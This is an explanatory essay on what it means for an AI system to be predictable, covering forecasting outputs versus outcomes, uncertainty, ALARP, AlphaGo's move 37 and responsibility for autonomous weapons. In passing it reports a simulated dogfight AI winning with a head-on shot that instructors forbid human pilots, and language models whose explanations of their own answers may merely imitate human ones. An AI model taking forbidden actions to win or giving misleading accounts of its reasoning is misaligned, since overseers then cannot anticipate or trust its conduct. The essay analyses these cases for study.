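# What it means for an AI system to be predictable

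## What is being asked when an AI system is called predictable

An AI system is predictable to the degree that someone can say, before it goes into use, what it will do. This definition follows *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022). Predictability in this sense matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system, and to a court deciding who pays when the system fails.

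*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog. The passengers have asked for an economical route and left the choice of roads and the style of driving to the car. Before they set off, they want an estimate of whether it will get them there safely. If the car runs off the road on the pass, engineers may well be able to explain why afterwards, but the question of predictability is whether anyone could have foreseen it before the car left. The paper raises the same point about a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel.

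### Output and outcome

A forecaster could have tried to predict either the car's output or the outcome of that trip. The *output* is whatever the system itself produces on one occasion. Here it was a series of actions: the car picked a road, held a certain speed, and braked at one point but not at another. For other systems, the output is a label or a piece of text. The *outcome* is what the output amounts to in use, such as a right answer, a safe journey or a harm. On that trip, the outcome was that the passengers did not arrive.

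Knowing what an AI system will do doesn't tell you what the outcome will be, or vice versa. For example, a driver who brakes late for a bend may do no harm on dry tarmac but end up in a ditch on ice. A driver can also take many different routes, at different speeds, and still get everyone to the same hotel unhurt.

Zhou and colleagues think the outcome is usually easier and more useful to forecast than the individual actions, because so many different drives end well. Nobody can list in advance every action the car will take, and the passengers would not need such a list. With some systems, a foreseeable output would defeat the purpose. A company that orders a marketing speech from a language model (a system that generates text) hopes for wording it would not have thought of itself, but it still wants to know beforehand whether the speech will keep to the outline, avoid offensive content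 and persuade people to buy.

Outcomes can also be harder to predict than outputs. The company could have the finished speech and still not know how many listeners will buy the product over the following months, since that depends on the listeners. And some people need to predict the output itself. The driver behind the car in the fog needs to know when it will brake, regardless of what happens to its passengers later.

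### How a trained system comes by its behaviour

A programmer who writes a braking system rule by rule decides what it does. One line might make the car brake if an obstacle is closer than forty metres, and another might halve the speed when the wipers are on. Anyone who can read the program can work out what it will do in a given situation. Long programs with many interacting rules do surprise their authors, but the authors can still read the rules.

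A trained system is made differently, without the developer writing rules about obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains for lay readers how this works in deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI. The developer sets up a neural network, which is a large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and feeds it examples. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, a training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and this repeats over a very large collection of examples. The network learns to detect patterns that nobody put in by hand. In a network for images, the first layers may come to pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

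The developer ends up with a very long list of numbers. Together with the input, those numbers determine the result as fully as a written rule would. But the list contains no rule about fog to look up, and the Safety Report says that the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood. A forecaster who wants to know how the car will handle fog therefore mostly has to run the system on foggy scenes, count how often it goes wrong, and assume that the next foggy scene will resemble the ones in the test.

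That assumption can fail because a test covers a finite number of scenes, which somebody has to choose. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists ways in which the risks of AI differ from those of traditional software. These include the difficulty of deciding what to test and the chance that the data behind a system do not represent the setting in which it will work. The Safety Report calls the resulting problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

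### Random draws

Many systems also involve chance. A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. The program running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different early pick can change everything that follows, so the same request may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The operator can remove this source of chance by always taking the most probable fragment, but this usually makes the output less varied.

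Chance of this sort limits how accurately anyone can forecast a system's behavior. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system that sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments at random. Even someone who knows where a complaint belongs can say only that the system has a one in five chance of sending it there.

Ordinary computers get the "random" numbers for these draws from a formula and a starting number, called the seed. An engineer who had the seed and could repeat the computation exactly would know the draws in advance.

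### Two kinds of uncertainty

Before the car leaves, its passengers don't know whether another driver will swerve into their lane, and nothing they could find out before departure would tell them. This kind of uncertainty is *irreducible*, or aleatoric. They also don't know how well the car's cameras detect the edge of a road in fog, but somebody could find out by driving the car in fog often enough. That kind of uncertainty is *reducible*, or epistemic. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers talk about uncertainty, most of the literature associates the irreducible kind with the scatter that remains when the same experiment is repeated many times, and the reducible kind with our state of knowledge.

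*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the modelling framework. In a richer model, which keeps track of more, apparent noise can turn out to have structure. The swerve looks like pure chance to the passengers, but a forecaster with accident records for every bend of the road would at least know where swerves tend to happen.

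Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between reducible and irreducible error. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a dispute over errors that come from choosing the wrong kind of model. Some researchers class these errors as irreducible because more data will not remove them, while others class them as reducible because a better-suited kind of model would.

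The phrase "more data" is too vague, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with an example in which observations can come from two places. At the first, every observation is a fair coin flip that carries no information about anything else. At the second, every observation shows the same hidden digit, a 0 or a 1, and the task is to forecast what an observer will see there. A single observation from the second place reveals the digit, but even a million from the first would not reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

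The car can be in the same position. If a sensor has a fault that shows only in fog, no quantity of clear-weather driving records will reveal it, but one test in fog might. Having a few foggy trips in the records helps less than one would hope. Young also analyzes a case where a small share of the observations comes from the second place, and the number of observations a forecaster needs is inversely proportional to that share. If one trip in ten thousand runs through fog, the forecaster needs something like ten thousand trips to learn much about how the car behaves in fog.

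So anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible should say what further information a forecaster could get in time. For example, the uncertainty in a random draw is irreducible for a user who cannot see the seed, but an engineer who has the seed has no uncertainty about the draw.

### Release, single use and update

"In time" is also ambiguous, because "deployment" can refer to a system's release or to a single use of it. A manufacturer *releases* a system when it puts the system on the market or into service. A *single use* is one journey, or one question to a chatbot. At release, the manufacturer has to forecast thousands of journeys by people it has never met, in future weather. The passengers have only one journey to consider and can see the conditions that day. The manufacturer may therefore be unable to foresee at release a failure on the pass that somebody could easily foresee on the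 morning of the trip. The reverse can also happen, since the manufacturer has the test records and the passengers do not.

An *update* is a later change that the developer makes to the weights or the software around them. Forecasts based on the old version's behaviour then need checking again. The world can also change while the system stays the same, for instance when a road authority introduces markings that appear in none of the training images. This is usually called drift, and NIST warns that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because of it.

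Updating is not always possible. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and the Safety Report points out that they cannot recall the model afterwards. These developers can hold a model back in response to an unfavorable forecast only before they release it.

### What a claim of predictability has to name

The question "Is the car predictable?" can be answered only if the person asking specifies what the forecast is about, who makes it, when, and from what information. The table gives these details for four situations that Zhou and colleagues describe.

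| Situation | What the forecast is about | Who makes it | From what information | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trip in fog | Safe arrival on this journey | The passengers | Route, weather, traffic, state of the car | Before departure |
| Homework with a chatbot | Whether the chatbot gets this exercise right | A student | The kind of exercise, the chatbot's record on similar ones | Before asking |
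| Safety filter on a language model | Whether the answer to this prompt will break the safety policy | A separate program | The prompt, safety scores of past answers to similar prompts | Before the model runs |
| Planning a new language model | Scores on a set of standard tests | The developer | Computing power, amount of data, size of the model | Before training |

Changing any one column can change the answer. Suppose the manufacturer says nine journeys in ten will end safely. That forecast about the fleet could be enough for an insurer, but the passengers want to know whether their own journey will end safely. A forecast can also cover the whole journey or only the next bend, and someone who is good at forecasting one may not be good at forecasting the other.

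Zhou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecaster: people, the system itself, and an *assessor*, which is a separate model that forecasts whether the system will succeed on a given case. Many systems give a numerical estimate of their own confidence, but one generally has to run the system to get it, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to run the system at all. An assessor can make its forecast without that run. People can forecast without a run or an assessor, though they may lack the test records or the training to use them well. An engineer with the logs may therefore find a system fairly predictable even when its passengers do not.

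Another of Zhou and colleagues' illustrations, a set of six imaginary cars, shows how predictability depends on the information available. The first car's success can be predicted from how winding the road is, and the second's from how thick the fog is. Predicting the next two requires both facts. The last two succeed and fail in a way that no simple combination of bends and fog captures. Someone with only a map would call the first car predictable and the second unpredictable, but would change their mind about the second after hearing the weather report. The last two might have a pattern that better facts or better methods would reveal, or they might have none.

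Timing matters even within a single use. A program that reads a finished answer and blocks it if necessary has an easier task than one that reads only the prompt, because it has more information. Waiting for the output may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it doesn't help passengers who want to know what a self-driving car will do before it moves.

### What can count as evidence

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question of whether AI systems are predictable. Conceptual argument can settle what the claim means, such as whether a system that is always wrong in the same way should count as predictable. Mathematics can measure how good a forecast is and sometimes prove that no forecaster of a given kind could do better.

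Experiments come closest to directly answering whether an AI system is predictable. Researchers ask a program or a person to forecast what the system will do, then run it and compare its behavior with the forecast. The result applies primarily to the system, forecasters and test cases used, and the evaluation gap between tests and real-world use is a reason for caution about applying it more widely.

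Records of AI systems in real use do not always show whether a failure was foreseeable. An accident that surprised everyone involved may have been foreseeable to someone who had looked, and a failure that someone foresaw and prevented may not be recorded. A court assigning liability often has to decide what a careful person should have foreseen. This can be much more than anyone did foresee, but much less than an ideal forecaster with every test record could have foreseen.

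## Why predictability is different from correctness

In a 2022 report on national security for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, Taddeo and colleagues base their definition of predictability on the question "what will an AI system do?" That question is separate from whether the system will do the right thing, and they use the term "the predictability problem" for both correct and incorrect outcomes. An outcome may follow logically from how the system works and still be part of the problem if nobody could have foreseen it when the system was deployed.

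Predictability in this sense comes in degrees. In a later paper, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli, Taddeo and colleagues describe a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable. They expect no real weapon to be at either end, because a fully predictable one would be a mechanism that hardly adapts to anything, and no military would field a completely unpredictable one.

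### Sources of surprise and the 2022 recommendations

Taddeo and colleagues give two reasons to expect surprises from AI systems. First, designing, developing and deploying a system involves many people and many steps, and nobody can account for every error or emergent behaviour that could result. Second, even a system with no known design or development errors may, once in use, produce outcomes that are "formally correct (but unwanted)" and that nobody could have foreseen. If that is right, better debugging will reduce the predictability problem but not remove it.

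Taddeo has since written a book on AI in defence. According to *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Modern Diplomacy's 2026 review of the book, she traces unpredictability to the technical features of machine learning, the setting in which a system operates, how people and machines work together, how data is selected and prepared, and "technical debt", meaning software shortcuts that engineers never went back to fix. For a self-driving car, the last four might be a flooded road, a passenger who grabs the wheel at the wrong moment, training images in which someone labelled wet tarmac as water, and an old patch to the steering code that interferes with a new one. *We're Not Done Yet*, guidance from the American research organisation MITRE, adds that people who share neither the developers' skills nor their goals will use a system in ways the developers did not anticipate.

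Good test results do not rule out these surprises. Two networks can get the same test score and still treat a particular foggy scene differently.

The 2022 report makes eight recommendations. The main one is that governance should centre on teams of people and machines rather than on AI systems alone. This makes sense because an analyst who accepts all of an AI system's recommendations and an analyst who checks each one can get different outcomes from identical outputs. The report also calls for shared standards for putting such teams together, certification schemes that assess how predictable a system is, and procedures for auditing the team. It recommends that anyone considering such a team for national security account for the predictability problem in the cost-benefit analysis, including its possible effects on human rights and democratic values.

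They propose managing the remaining risk by adapting ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from British safety regulation. Blanchard and colleagues explain that it sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. An operator may take a tolerable risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. Taddeo and colleagues add that the acceptable level of risk should fall as the impact of the decisions rises. On that principle, a program that sorts office mail can be allowed to surprise its users more often than one that helps the police decide whom to arrest.

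ALARP is hard to apply here because sorting a risk requires estimating how likely the harm is, and good estimates are hard to get for an unpredictable system. Taddeo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework would not be enough on its own. Blanchard and colleagues partly address the problem by asking assessors to also grade the knowledge behind each estimate, based on how much relevant data there is, whether the assumptions are valid, and how far experts agree. An assessor could then treat an estimate of "one in a thousand" differently depending on whether it came from a long series of test drives or from a guess.

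### Three meanings of "logically correct"

An AI system's output can follow from the system's workings, meet a specification, or be the right answer even if nobody could have predicted it. People sometimes defend a surprising system by saying that what it did was logically correct, and they may mean any of these three things.

An output *follows from the system's workings* when the program, its learned weights, the input and any random draws determine it. Wrong outputs do this as much as right ones. Imagine a braking system that measures how dark the patch of road ahead looks on a scale from 0 to 10, doubles the number, and brakes if the result is above 6. On a clear day a stationary lorry measures 5, which doubles to 10, and the car brakes. In fog the same lorry measures 2, which doubles to 4, and the car drives into it. The computer did the sum correctly both times, and anyone who knew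 how dark a lorry looks in fog could have predicted the crash. If the system used billions of learned weights instead of a single multiplication, the crash would still follow from them, but nobody could predict it by reading the numbers.

Like the braking system, many systems that surprise people involve no chance. An essay in Edge's collection *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) cites chaos theory and computer science to argue that non-random systems produce surprises on their own. The essay also claims that every aspect of the world is fundamentally unpredictable, which goes too far, because the braking system performs a single multiplication and is predictable.

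An output *meets a specification* when it satisfies a written requirement. If the requirement is to stop for any object within forty metres, a car that halts on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag has met it. The engineers who wrote the requirement were thinking of lorries, and the stop could surprise them as much as it surprises the driver behind. Verification checks a system against the written requirement, and validation checks it against the intended purpose. Zhou and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models have no specification to verify against, so nobody can defend their output by saying that it met one.

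The *right answer* is the one that is correct by the standard of the task, which can differ from what the instructions said. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner. The car takes a peaceful detour instead, because the winding short road has made this passenger sick before. The detour is arguably the right choice even though it breaks the instruction. Whether the passenger could have predicted it is a separate question, which depends on things like whether they knew that the car keeps a record of earlier trips.

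The phrase "formally correct (but unwanted)" can describe an output that follows from the system's workings or one that meets a specification. It doesn't fit right answers well, since people usually want those. But the definition of predictability that Taddeo and colleagues use also covers right answers that no one could foresee.

### The ISO definition, reliability and explainability

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines predictability as a property of an AI system that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about its output. Under this definition, as under Taddeo and colleagues', a predictable system need not be correct, because only the assumptions have to be reliable. If users can reliably assume that a translation program will mistranslate every proverb, the program is predictable in that respect.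 The standard is more specific about who must be able to predict the output, but it doesn't set a time by which they must be able to do so.

The standard has separate entries for reliability and explainability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) compiles definitions of terms that a panel of experts from fields such as medicine, aerospace and defence raised when asked about trust in AI. It describes reliability as a demonstrated capacity to accomplish specific tasks, measured by past performance. It distinguishes reliability from predictability because a failure can be predictable.

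Zhou and colleagues compare six imaginary cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. Their records make them look equally reliable, but some are much easier to predict than others.

High reliability makes one kind of forecast easy. If a car completes 999 in 1,000 journeys safely, a forecaster who always predicts a safe arrival will seldom be wrong. But that forecaster will miss every accident, so passengers will get no warning before one.

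Explainability means accounting for what a system did, which Zhou and colleagues say happens after the event. Passengers can know when to trust a car without understanding its software, as long as they can judge from the weather and the road when it will cope. An explanation can improve later forecasts if it identifies a cause that will recur and that somebody can spot in time. A language model's explanations of its own answers are weaker evidence, because the model can just imitate how people explain themselves.

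### What an operator can do

An operator who knows that a system will be right can plan around the result before it arrives. A dispatcher who knows that a delivery robot will manage today's round can promise customers a time and send the human drivers elsewhere. *Predictability is underrated*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes the general point that predictable people are easy for others to plan around. But even after a long run of successes, the dispatcher cannot assume that the robot will also manage its round when it snows.

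An error that the operator foresees need not do any harm, because the operator can choose not to use the system. Zhou and colleagues describe a team that uses four language models with different prices to reformat data. With a good forecast of how each model will do on an item, the team can send the item to the cheapest model that will get it right, or hold it back if none will. Sometimes the operator can predict the wrong output itself and correct for it, just as a person can navigate with a compass that always points south. More often, the operator can predict only that the system will fail, and then has to get the job done some other way.

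The warning also has to come early enough. Zhou and colleagues caution that keeping a person at the wheel to take over in difficult conditions can make things worse if that person cannot tell far enough ahead when those conditions are coming.

An operator can take only general precautions against an error that nobody has foreseen. Blanchard and colleagues list several for weapons, such as confining the system to an area, being able to switch it off remotely, and limiting how long it operates. These are feasible because hardware and software limit what a system can do, even when nobody can predict which of those things it will do. But the operator cannot refuse the one job that will go wrong, or warn the person it will hurt. An investigation afterwards may at least allow the next operator to foresee the same error.

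Somebody could have foreseen some of these errors. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the parties who could help foresee it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. If she is right, everyone's surprise at an error is poor evidence that it was unforeseeable.

That leaves the system that is right in a way its operator did not expect.

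### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, writes that a player has about 250 options at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns. That makes roughly 250 to the power of 150, or 10 to the power of 360, possible sequences, which is too many for any person or computer to examine.

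Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, was judging the match and recalled first thinking that humans never play this move because it is bad. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and later commentators considered move 37 decisive. Fan Hui came to admire how it made all the earlier stones work together, and Lee Sedol called it creative and beautiful. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

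The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual the move was for a human player, not how hard it was to forecast AlphaGo. An engineer who ran a second copy of the program on the same position would presumably have had a much better chance of predicting the move than the commentators did.

Simpson offers two reasons why AlphaGo came up with such moves. It played against itself repeatedly, so it could try types of move that people had dismissed as unwise and keep the ones that led to wins. It also maximised the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a big one. People tend to prefer the big win, partly because a large lead is usually a sign that they will win.

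Simpson calls AlphaGo's move 37 an example of "unpredictable brilliance". The person who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board did not have to decide whether to play it, but Simpson imagines a military commander who must decide whether to follow a program's recommendations. One day the program recommends a course of action with obvious risks and no benefit that she can see. If she follows her own judgement instead, she can defend the decision by the accepted standards of her profession, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she follows the program, she is accountable for what happens. Examining the recommendation more closely may not help her decide, since experts examined move 37 and thought it was a mistake.

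Taddeo and colleagues count surprising outcomes as part of the predictability problem even when they are correct. The best reason for this seems to be that a brilliant surprise and a blunder can look exactly alike until the result is known, and a commander has to act before then.

### Whether a correct surprise counts against a system

The ISO definition of predictability is about the output. Zhou and colleagues describe predictability in nearly the same words, but with "outcome" in place of "output", because they would rather forecast outcomes. They do not object to surprising outputs as such. People often want novelty from AI, as with the text for a wedding invitation or an illustration for a magazine. On their view, a move that nobody expected does not count against AlphaGo if someone could predict how likely AlphaGo was to win.

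Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, supports this position with a chess example in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He compares Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with a weaker player, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to foresee either man's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, and in any given position he would make the same guess for both players. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his forecasts of individual moves, but it does lead him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. The game can then prove him right or wrong. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a LessWrong post about another of his essays, describes this as a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

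The chess example shows that a person can forecast an outcome well while knowing almost nothing about the outputs that lead to it. How far this applies to other tasks depends on how much they resemble chess.

In chess, the rules define winning, and how a player wins within them doesn't matter. Simpson describes simulated dogfights that an AI won 5–0 against human-controlled fighter jets. The AI strongly tended to fire while flying straight at its opponent. Human pilots avoid this shot because it is extremely dangerous, and their instructors forbid it in training. Someone could have correctly predicted the winner of all five fights without foreseeing that the AI would win this way. The tactic hurts nobody in a simulation, but an air force would want to know about it before putting the same program into a real aircraft. Simpson makes a related point about AlphaGo, which wasn't built to maximise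 its margin of victory. The choice of what to maximise made little difference in Go, but it is likely to matter a lot in an open-ended real situation.

Zhou and colleagues answer this in their car example by defining success to include all the benefits and drawbacks that people care about. If the air force counts the risk of collision as a drawback, a head-on attack lowers the score, and a forecast of the score will reflect that. But somebody has to list the drawbacks beforehand, and to include head-on passes they need some idea that the program might fly that way. So even a forecaster who cares only about outcomes has to foresee something about outputs, at least the kinds of thing the system might do. And if nobody can account for every emergent behaviour, as Taddeo and colleagues maintain, nobody can be sure that the list is complete. The approach is safest where the measure captures harm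 whatever its cause, as a record of safe arrivals does when a passenger is injured. It is riskier where the harm falls on people whom the measure leaves out, such as the residents of a quiet street that the car has started using as a short cut.

A chess program is also confined to its board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it will not knock over the board. This is partly why predicting the winner is enough. A language model that can send emails and make payments has no such boundary unless somebody builds one. Without one, predicting that it will complete the task leaves much more uncertainty about what it will do along the way.

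Yudkowsky's confidence in Kasparov also rests on a long record of games. A headquarters with a new decision program may have only simulations, and Simpson says it is a separate question how well the simulated dogfights predict real combat. Without a relevant record, the commander cannot assume that the program's strange recommendations usually work out.

Finally, the only other person in a chess game is an opponent, whom a player is glad to surprise. *Predictability is underrated* argues that being predictable is useful everywhere except in a conflict, where it helps to be unpredictable. The commander wants her plans to surprise the enemy, but the units on her own side have to coordinate with one another, and a plan that none of them expected slows them down even if it turns out to be excellent.

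Very little of this applies to the wedding invitation, because the couple can read the text before they send it and ask for another if they dislike it. Even for weapons, Blanchard and colleagues accept that a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

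## Why foresight at the time of deployment is the test

Taddeo and colleagues tie predictability to what can be foreseen at deployment. The best reason for choosing that moment is that somebody then has to decide whether to use the system, and a forecast helps that person only if it comes before the decision. The test could instead have been whether engineers could foresee an outcome while designing the system, or whether investigators could make sense of it afterwards.

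### The timing of the decision

Suppose the passengers are deciding at eight in the morning whether to let the car drive them over the pass, wait, or take the train. A forecast can help them choose only if it relies on information they already have or could get before leaving, such as the weather report or the car's record in fog. Anything they learn at noon is too late to inform that decision.

The engineers who designed the car years earlier knew how its cameras worked, but not that these people would cross this pass on this foggy morning. They could make conditional forecasts, for example that the car copes badly when visibility falls below fifty metres. To apply that forecast to the trip, somebody has to know the visibility on the pass, and nobody can know that until shortly before departure.

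Suppose the car goes off the road, and investigators find that low sun had reflected off a wet crash barrier and hidden the edge of the road from the camera. They may be right, but they had only one event to explain, and they had the wreck, the recording and the exact second at which the car went wrong. A forecaster would have had to pick out this combination of circumstances from an enormous number of others, most of them harmless. Holland Michel (2020) observes in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that some failures arise only from a very specific set of interacting circumstances. Testing a system against every such combination could be extremely difficult.

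The explanation does help with later decisions, because once the investigators publish it, other passengers can watch for low sun and wet barriers. A failure that was unforeseeable in March can therefore be foreseeable by May, even though the car has not changed, so any claim that a failure was foreseeable should specify when.

The test should consider what a person could have found out as well as what they knew. Otherwise, operators could use their own failure to investigate as an excuse. When discussing liability, Zhou and colleagues set a high standard by asking whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. The word "conceivable" may go too far, because a method invented in 2030 cannot guide a decision in 2026.

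The test is foresight at deployment because deployment is usually the last decision before the system can affect people outside the company that built it. What engineers can foresee at design time also matters, and should guide choices such as whether to fit a cheaper camera.

### Technical and operational predictability

An operator deciding whether to use a system usually has its test results. Holland Michel's distinction between two kinds of predictability helps explain how useful those results are. *Technical predictability* is how closely a system's performance matches its performance in testing, in earlier uses or on its training data. It depends on how often and for how long the outputs are correct, and on how well the system handles data unlike any it has processed before. *Operational predictability* is how well someone can anticipate the system's individual actions once it is in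 use in a particular place.

Holland Michel describes a fully autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and performs just as it did in testing, the people who send it in don't know what it will find, so they cannot know exactly which actions it will take. Holland Michel holds that all autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability of this kind, even when they do not fail.

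The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar distinction for weapons. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* describes predictability in a narrow sense as knowing how the system carries out its task. The ICRC also considers autonomous weapons unpredictable in a broader sense, because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place that the person who activated them does not know.

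A system can match its test results and still surprise its operator. Suppose a car completes 95 per cent of clear-weather trips without trouble and 60 per cent of foggy ones. If one test trip in ten was foggy, the overall figure in the test report is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5 per cent. A taxi firm in a valley where half the trips are foggy buys the car and gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60, or 77.5 per cent, even though the car handles each kind of weather exactly as it did in testing. The firm could have avoided the surprise by asking for separate figures for clear and foggy trips.

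But the firm cannot ask for a figure on a condition that no test covered. In *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on data problems in military systems, Holland Michel (2021) warns that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". An operator can be sure that such failures will happen without knowing what they will be.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example of the difference foresight makes. If testing reveals that a targeting camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for people, and nothing similar came up in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

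No autonomous system would pass a test that required people to anticipate its every action, so it makes more sense to require them to foresee only what matters to the decision to deploy it. The people with the drone need to foresee whether it will bring back a usable map and whether it might hurt someone sheltering in the tunnels.

### The responsibility gap

Foresight matters for blame as well as for choice, since it seems unfair to blame people for something they could not have foreseen. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues on this basis that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

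Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. The same goes for a candle, although its instructions are unwritten. A person who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

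A manual cannot describe in advance how a machine will behave if the machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has adjusted its own settings since installation, so it could not have predicted or prevented the wait. The manufacturer may even have a proof that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that does not limit how long a particular passenger waits on a particular day. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

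One reply is that the building's manager chose to install the lift. She doesn't control where it goes on a given day, but she picked one that learns by trial and error, so it will make errors. If she knew this, she could foresee that some passengers would wait too long, even though she couldn't say which ones. Whether she deserves blame depends on what was at stake and what else she could have installed. A few long waits may be acceptable if waits are shorter overall. Installing a lift that might learn to open its doors onto an empty shaft would be reckless, even if nobody could predict when or on which floor it would happen.

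Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He thinks tasks such as traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. That could excuse the manager, but if the need for the lift justified the risk, somebody still chose to take it, and the choice was defensible.

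He also considers statistics useless for settling responsibility, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this one could still make an error. That is true, but the manager is choosing for thousands of rides, and she needs the error rate to make that decision.

The same dispute has arisen over autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when such weapons cause war crimes, it is often impossible to identify anyone, human or machine, who can appropriately be held morally responsible. An essay on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre replies that, for a wide class of these weapons, at least one person is usually responsible. It concedes that responsibility is less clear in some accidents, but denies that such accidents are a reason to prefer less sophisticated weapons such as guns and missiles. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson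 and Müller, 2016) defends the moral permissibility of killer robots and denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

Blaming the person who chose to deploy a system is easiest to justify when that person could foresee the kind of harm that followed, and harder when the harm is of an entirely new kind. The manager surely knew that something unexpected might happen, but so does anyone who lights a candle, so this knowledge alone is a weak basis for blame. The case against her would be stronger if trials had produced repeated surprises, or if she had skipped the trials.

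### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that a volunteer could close the gap. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a response to them, summarises their proposal as allowing a military to use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", because the person hopes this won't happen but agrees to take the blame if it does.

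Taddeo and Blanchard, like Matthias, think it would be unfair to impose this responsibility on someone who could not foresee the outcome. The person must therefore accept it voluntarily, not just acquire it with a rank or an office, and must have a good understanding of the weapon and the place where it will operate. They want defence institutions to provide that information, buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable each weapon is, and have a process for correcting mistakes.

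Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons with a non-lethal purpose, such as disabling equipment. An officer who took the gambit with a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but they argue that soldiers did so on the understanding that an enemy would kill them intentionally and under shared rules. A death caused by a machine's unintended behaviour breaks that understanding.

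The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons depends on a weapon's purpose, so a weapon classed as non-lethal can still kill. One meant to disable a radar, for example, can kill the technician standing next to it. Taddeo and Blanchard ask for a high level of assurance that the risk of such deaths is as low as possible. So even with non-lethal weapons, someone has to forecast how likely a death is before anyone may take the gambit.

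The officer also learns nothing new about the weapon by volunteering. Volunteering may make the officer more careful, and it gives the victims someone to hold accountable, but they still get no warning. A person who accepts a risk without any estimate of its size is hardly making an informed choice, so the gambit cannot replace foresight at deployment.

### When deployment happens

The test is easy to apply when one person switches on one machine for one job. Many systems are harder to fit to it.

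A manufacturer releasing a car and a family getting into it make separate decisions, and each decision needs its own forecast. At release, the manufacturer can foresee that this type of car might crash on a mountain pass, but no one can foresee the danger to a particular family until the day of the drive.

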